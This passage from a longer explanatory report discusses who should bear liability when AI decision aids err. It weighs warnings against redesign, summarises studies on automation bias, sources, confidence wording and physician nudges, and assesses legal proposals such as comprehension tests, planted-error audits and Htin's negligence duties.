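The case only partly fits Elish's idea. The operator had no say in the software, the disabled automatic braking or the empty second seat, and she alone faced criminal charges. But she had a brake pedal, and the road was dry and lit, so someone watching it would probably have had time to slow down.

Some overseers are careless, and people who expect to answer for their mistakes tend to take more care, as the students in Skitka and colleagues' study did. If overseers knew that only the company would face consequences, some would probably look at their phones more. That is a good reason to keep them responsible for things they control, such as where they look.

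An operator's inattention is a much weaker reason to excuse the company than to blame the operator. A firm can discipline an operator who ignores the road and still pay the victim in full, because punishing carelessness is separate from compensating for harm. Long, uneventful shifts predictably make people inattentive, so a company that relies on a lone operator should expect some lapses.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

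The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. That party then has a reason to prevent such accidents, and society spends as little as possible on accidents and prevention combined.

Suppose 10,000 units of a product are in use, and each year 1 in 1,000 causes an accident that costs the victim $200,000. That makes ten accidents and $2 million of harm a year. The company could redesign the product for $600,000 a year and prevent 80% of the harm, or print a warning for $10,000 a year and prevent 5%. (All the figures are invented.)

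| | Harm that remains | Total cost to everyone | Cost to a company that pays a third of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $2.0 million | $2.0 million | $667,000 |
| Warning | $1.9 million | $1.91 million | $643,000 |
| Redesign | $400,000 | $1.0 million | $733,000 |

The redesign is clearly best for everyone together, but a company that pays for a third of the harm saves $90,000 a year by choosing the warning. It does better with the redesign only if its share exceeds about 39%, where the extra harm it pays for under the warning equals the extra cost of the redesign.

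A warning can also lower the company's share of the harm, as it did in Laughery and colleagues' experiments. Suppose juries would put 60% of the harm on the company without a warning and a third with one. The company would then pay $1.2 million a year if it did nothing, $840,000 with the redesign alone and $643,000 with the warning. The warning saves the company $557,000 compared with doing nothing, but about $507,000 of that is harm that other people now pay for. The total saving, counting the company and everyone else, is only $90,000.

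With different numbers, the same argument supports warnings. If the warning prevented just over half of the harm, its total cost would match the redesign's, and at 60% it would be $810,000. Putting on gloves takes a few seconds, and no redesign will make acid harmless, so someone who ignores the gloves beside a bottle of acid may well be the cheapest avoider.

Users' actual behavior is what counts, though. Accidents will still happen if hardly anyone takes a precaution, even one that needs only a minute of each user's time. Makers can test how many users take it before they choose a warning over a redesign.

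Careful users can fairly object to this reasoning. The redesign costs $60 a year per unit, and users who would have followed the warning pay that for protection against other people's carelessness. If users were the only people hurt, it would be reasonable to let them choose between a cheaper version with a warning and a safer, more expensive one.

### People who never saw the warning

That choice isn't available to a pedestrian, or to a patient whose scan goes through software she has never heard of. They didn't agree to anything and can't do what the manual recommends. Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk, which a court could count against her, but she hadn't ignored an instruction about Uber's software.

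In one of the accidents in Laughery and colleagues' experiments, a woman took ibuprofen late in pregnancy, and her baby was born with brain damage. Students put 91% of the responsibility on the mother when the label had a warning, compared with 51% when it didn't. The warning is a reason to blame her, at least if she could be expected to read it, but the baby needs the same care either way. The students divided responsibility for the accident but were not asked who should pay for that care.

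Shifting blame onto users can leave such victims without full compensation. Suppose a driver with $50,000 of insurance and no savings relies on a faulty driver assistance system and causes a pedestrian $200,000 of harm. If a jury puts all of the fault on the driver because of a warning in the manual, the pedestrian gets $50,000. If it puts a third of the fault on the company and each side pays only its own share, the pedestrian gets about $117,000. If the company has to cover whatever the driver can't pay, the pedestrian gets the full $200,000. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) note in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* that economists have found a case for that last rule when users can't pay for the harm they do. Hospitals are usually insured, so a patient is less likely to go uncompensated than a pedestrian.

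### Should the AI company or the expert pay?

De Chiara and colleagues built an economic model of an expert, such as a doctor, who uses AI to choose between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option benefits the doctor but sometimes seriously harms a patient. The AI advises for or against it, but when the AI hallucinates, its advice is no better than chance. The doctor loses reputation if the patient is harmed, and can pay for a check that catches some hallucinations. The AI company can spend money to improve accuracy, but the doctor can't see how much it spent.

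In the researchers' numerical example, the risky option is worth 4 to the doctor. It turns out badly 30% of the time, in which case the patient loses 20 and the doctor loses 4 in reputation. Checking lowers the payoff by 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations.

Under the model's formulas, a doctor who is liable ignores an AI that is reliable (free of hallucination) less than about 14% of the time. Between 14% and 89%, she uses it and checks every recommendation in favour of the risky option. Above 89%, she follows it without checking, because a check no longer catches enough errors to be worth the effort. If the AI company is liable for advice she follows, she never checks. This supports the worry that relieving overseers of responsibility makes them careless.

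But if only the doctor is liable, the AI company spends nothing on accuracy, because buyers can't see an improvement and so won't pay more for it. When the company is liable, it invests in accuracy to reduce the damages it has to pay.

Which effect matters more depends on how good the technology already is. In the illustration, making the doctor liable gives the better overall result when the technology's starting reliability is between about 14% and 65%, where her checks are valuable. Above that range, making the company liable is better. More generally, De Chiara and colleagues found that making the expert liable can be the better rule only if it leads to worthwhile checking, so the best rule may change as AI improves. They also considered making the company liable only if the expert has checked. This encourages checking, but some of it is wasteful because experts may check just to escape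 liability. Courts also need proof that the expert checked.

The model assumes that experts estimate risks correctly, but real experts are prone to automation bias. It also assumes that the AI company improves accuracy only to avoid paying damages, though real companies also compete for customers and worry about their reputations.

The result changes if buyers can observe the AI's accuracy. The AI company can then charge more for a better product, so it has a reason to invest in accuracy even when the expert is liable, and the expert still has a reason to check the AI's output. In theory, good disclosure can therefore make it efficient to put liability on the user. A general warning wouldn't be enough, because the radiologist's hospital would need accuracy figures it could trust and compare before buying. The hospital would also need enough money or insurance to compensate the patients it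 harmed.

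## What works better than more warnings?

Changing the product usually works better than adding a warning, and safety engineers have long ranked design changes above warnings. For errors that nobody can remove by changing the design, the most promising measures help users while they are deciding, such as a link to a source or a signal that an answer is doubtful. These measures take time, and some lead people to reject good advice. Lawmakers could also require evidence that users understand a product, or that overseers catch its errors.

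### Design first, then safeguards, then information

Under the engineers' ranking, a company first tries to remove a hazard by design, then adds a safeguard if it can't, and relies on information only for the risk that remains. A guard on a saw protects a tired worker who never read the manual. The maker of the nodule software would first try to train it to read blurred scans as well as clear ones. If that failed, the software could reject blurred scans or send them to a second radiologist. The maker would use a sentence in the manual only for the risk that was left.

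The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which already covers this kind of software, and ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, contain the same ranking. The AI Act follows it too. Under the European Commission's *Article 9* text, a provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". It must then, where appropriate, add measures to control the risks it can't eliminate. The instructions required by Article 13 come third, along with any training for deployers. So once Article 9 applies, a company shouldn't be able to deal with a fixable weakness just by describing it in the manual.

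However, Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. It might not cover the risk that a radiologist misses a cancer purely because the hospital gave her too many scans.

The ranking also doesn't settle how to handle risks that remain after good design. A design change can reduce one risk and increase another, as when a more sensitive detector marks more harmless spots. Device law partly addresses this by requiring manufacturers to reduce risks only as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefits and risks. Under the AI Act, the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", and the provider makes that judgement first.

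Some measures don't fit neatly into one level of the ranking. For example, a light beside a doubtful mark on a scan gives the user information, but the company has to build it into the product. The ranking is a good reason to prefer the light to a paragraph in the manual, though it doesn't help in choosing between a light, a link and a delay.

Better AI doesn't remove the need to choose either. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which laypeople using a medical chatbot identified the relevant conditions less often than the chatbot did alone, and no more often than people using their ordinary resources.

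### Sources and explanations

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from an invented AI called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
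|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot got wrong.)

Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a good warning should. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. But chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked, so the second and fourth rows are probably the most realistic comparison. In that comparison, sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by only about six percentage points.

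Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people got 37.0% of the questions right if they opened a source, compared with 24.2% if they had sources but didn't open any. Questions took about twice as long when people opened a source (2.1 minutes against 1.1). People chose whether to click, so some of the difference may come from more careful people clicking more. The sources were also real and mostly accurate. A chatbot that cites irrelevant or invented pages could do harm, because in this experiment sources made people more confident in their final answers even when Theta was wrong.

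Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with such explanations, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Kim and colleagues therefore think highlighting contradictions is promising, though they didn't test it.

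Experts may get more from an explanation when they can check its reasoning. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases with an AI's help. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Highlighting the parts of an image that an AI used seems to help less. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*, describes a 2023 study of 457 clinicians whose accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a biased AI. Adding highlights to the chest X-rays did little to restore it.

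### Matching the wording to the AI's confidence

A language model's internal probabilities often give some indication of whether its answer is right, but its wording may sound equally sure either way. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this loss of information in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models they tested gave the right one the higher probability about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right one higher only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

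The researchers then had the models write versions that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident when the wording was more confident. Their confidence also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings in which the stated confidence matched the model's own. In this subset, people were less overconfident on average and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

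The participants' own answers did not improve. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they gave the same answer as the AI 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of those questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it, like the people in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment who couldn't judge fake reviews. An honest "I am not sure" would be worth more to someone who, unlike these participants, can look the answer up, order another test or ask a colleague.

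### Making people think first

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in three quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its advice immediately, with an explanation. Others had to decide on their own first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. These three designs worked about equally well, so the table combines them.

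| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice after a step meant to prompt thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| In all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The extra step more than tripled the share of people who got the answer right when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient roughly 72% of the time if they saw the advice immediately and 67% if they had to think first. So thinking first seems to have led people to reject some good advice as well as bad, though a difference this small could be chance.

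The AI's accuracy matters here for the same reason it does with general warnings. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, the extra step would lower their overall accuracy from about 69% to 65%.

Bo and colleagues found a similar drawback with advice that only implied its answer. When people estimated the number of beans in a jar, this format raised the share who ignored bad advice from 15% to 43%, but lowered the share who moved towards good advice from 91% to 67%. People also took much longer.

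Users may resist such designs. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system less. They also found the designs with an extra step more complex. A 30-second wait on each of 60 daily scans would add half an hour to a radiologist's day. The benefits were also uneven. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, people who enjoy demanding thought went from 2% to 11% correct when the AI was wrong, while others went from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be chance.

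For the radiologist, the closest equivalent is to read each scan before seeing the software's marks. Jurors also seem to regard this as more careful. It makes the most sense where a missed error does serious harm and the department has time for it.

### A traffic light for doctors

The most relevant test of a case-specific cue for professionals is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial that Qazi, Ali and colleagues posted in June 2026. In the trial, 72 physicians with training in AI each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

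Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also got a nudge that combined an upfront disclosure with a case-specific cue. The disclosure, at the top of the panel, was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The cue, beside each recommendation, was a percentage and a red, orange or green light. Three AI models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated the recommendation, and the software averaged their ratings to produce the cue.

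According to the trial's registration, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green at 100%. A standard safety warning stayed on the screen even when the light was green. Sessions lasted about 75 minutes, and physicians read prepared text instead of writing their own prompts, so skill at prompting couldn't affect the result.

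Reviewers scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. They assessed the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it would be about 15 points in those cases. In the same research group's 2025 trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by 14 points over six cases, although that trial used a different model and different physicians.

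This is good evidence that a cue at the moment of decision can help trained professionals, but it doesn't show which part of the nudge worked. The light seems more likely to have helped, because in Behzad and colleagues' experiment confidence figures for each case made a difference, while a notice about overall accuracy made no detectable difference. The total score also combines how many errors physicians caught with how much good advice they rejected, and a hospital would want to know these separately.

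The rule for a red light could cause some of the second problem. Suppose ChatGPT is right 90% of the time, and the three models rate a recommendation at 95%, 90% and 79%. The average is 88%, which is below 90%, so the light is red. But if the ratings are accurate, the recommendation is still very probably right. A physician who treats red as "wrong" would reject at least seven good recommendations for every error avoided.

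Planted errors may also be easier to flag than natural ones. Other models can detect a mistake that a researcher inserts into a good answer, but a model's own mistake may come from a case that is hard for every model, so all three raters could share it. One of the raters was the same model that had written the advice.

If three models can reliably spot a bad recommendation, the company could have the software revise or withhold it before a physician sees it. Under the engineers' ranking, the company should try that first and use the light for cases where the models' results are too uncertain to justify withholding the recommendation. Either way, the company has to run three extra models for each recommendation.

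Nudges have worked in hospitals outside such tests. *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a review, found that 19 of 24 nudges improved the delivery of care. But many of these nudges changed a default, such as the standard order for a drug or test, and following a default takes less effort than responding to a signal to think again.

### Requiring proof that users understand

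The law professor Lauren Willis proposed in 2015 that the law should judge companies by what their customers understand rather than by what the companies disclose. A company would have to show, through independent tests of its actual customers, that enough of them knew the important facts about a product. It could use any mixture of text, video or design to inform them.

For the nodule software, an independent tester might question a random sample of the radiologists who use it. The company would pass if, say, 80% could name the scans on which the software misses most nodules. A manual that stayed with the hospital's technical staff would then count against the company, which would deal with a problem that Article 13 leaves open. Companies can get people's attention when they want it, as their advertising shows, but this company might also decide that fixing a weakness is cheaper than teaching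 thousands of people about it.

A company could game the test by coaching users on the exact questions or sending a reminder the day before, so testers would have to vary the questions and keep the dates secret. Even if a company passed honestly, its users might not act on what they knew. Most Dutch people knew the warning about borrowing money by heart, but it had no detectable effect on what they did. Comprehension tests are therefore best suited to choices where people mainly need knowledge, such as whether to buy a product or accept a fee.

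### Requiring proof that overseers catch errors

Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. At their most demanding level, the human and the AI together do better than either alone. A regulator could ask for evidence of this, as Green proposed for government agencies.

The obvious way to test overseers is to plant errors. Airport security software already does something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags and then notifying the screener. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a radiology study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3%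 to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A hospital that got results like these would know it couldn't rely on its overseers, even if they had a good manual.

The provider could run such a test before sale, and the hospital could repeat it with its own staff and workload. Both have reasons to cheat, and could do so by planting obvious errors, using their best radiologists or testing on a quiet morning. An outside body should choose the errors and the dates, and compare the results with those of the AI alone. Staff could also pass by rejecting nearly everything, so the test must count the correct AI answers they reject.

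A realistic test also needs a lot of scans, because errors should be as rare in the test as they are in practice. People catch more errors when errors are common, and in Dratsch and colleagues' study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. Suppose a hospital wants to know, to within about ten percentage points, whether its radiologists catch 70% of errors. It would need about 80 errors. If the software errs on 2% of scans, that means about 4,000 scans, or 80 days of work for one radiologist who reads 50 a day. Ten radiologists could do it in eight days, but the hospital would learn little about any one of them.

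Planted errors take time from real patients, and the software must reveal each one before it reaches a report. But they could keep overseers alert, because they allow the immediate feedback that helped Mackworth's observers. They also measure what oversight is supposed to achieve more directly than the other legal options here. They work only where someone knows the right answer, so they are much harder to use in hiring than in radiology.

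### Htin's duties for deployers and developers

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* (2026), the lawyer Nanda Min Htin proposed changing what courts count as negligence. American courts often use Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a company is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. In the earlier example, a blur check cost $200,000 a year and prevented five missed cancers. If each missed cancer causes $400,000 in losses, the check prevents $2 million of harm, so leaving it out is negligent.

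Htin argues that the formula fails for human oversight because nobody can quantify the effort it requires. If an AI detects patterns that people can't see, no amount of effort lets a radiologist verify them. Htin would replace this vague burden with duties that a court can check.

Deployers would have to organise the work around what people can do. A judge might have to write down reasons before seeing a risk score, for example, and a hospital would have to train staff on simulated failures. If an AI caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume its developer had been negligent. The developer could rebut this by showing it had followed a recognised standard, such as the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Developers and deployers would both have to keep monitoring the system, and deployers would report major failures and near misses to a central database.

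This spreads responsibility more sensibly than a rule that only requires human oversight. But a court would mostly check documents, and a company could produce them without making its product much safer. NIST's framework describes a process and sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. A developer that followed it could also escape liability, so a patient might get no compensation from that company after a serious error.

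Some of the required measures also lack good evidence. Under Htin's proposal, using an opaque AI in high-stakes work without aids such as maps of the data it relied on would be a breach of duty. Such maps did little to help in the study of 457 clinicians. A court could avoid this problem by asking for the results of planted-error tests, which European courts can order a company to disclose in a lawsuit.

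The database is the strongest part of the proposal, because it would collect failures that no one had thought to test for. Insurers could use it to set premiums, and other developers would have to fix weaknesses it revealed. But reporting every near miss makes a hospital look worse than one that reports none. American aviation deals with this by keeping pilots' voluntary reports confidential and giving the pilots some protection from penalties. Htin wants the reports to help define negligence, which gives hospitals and developers a reason not to report failures unless the law offers them similar protection.
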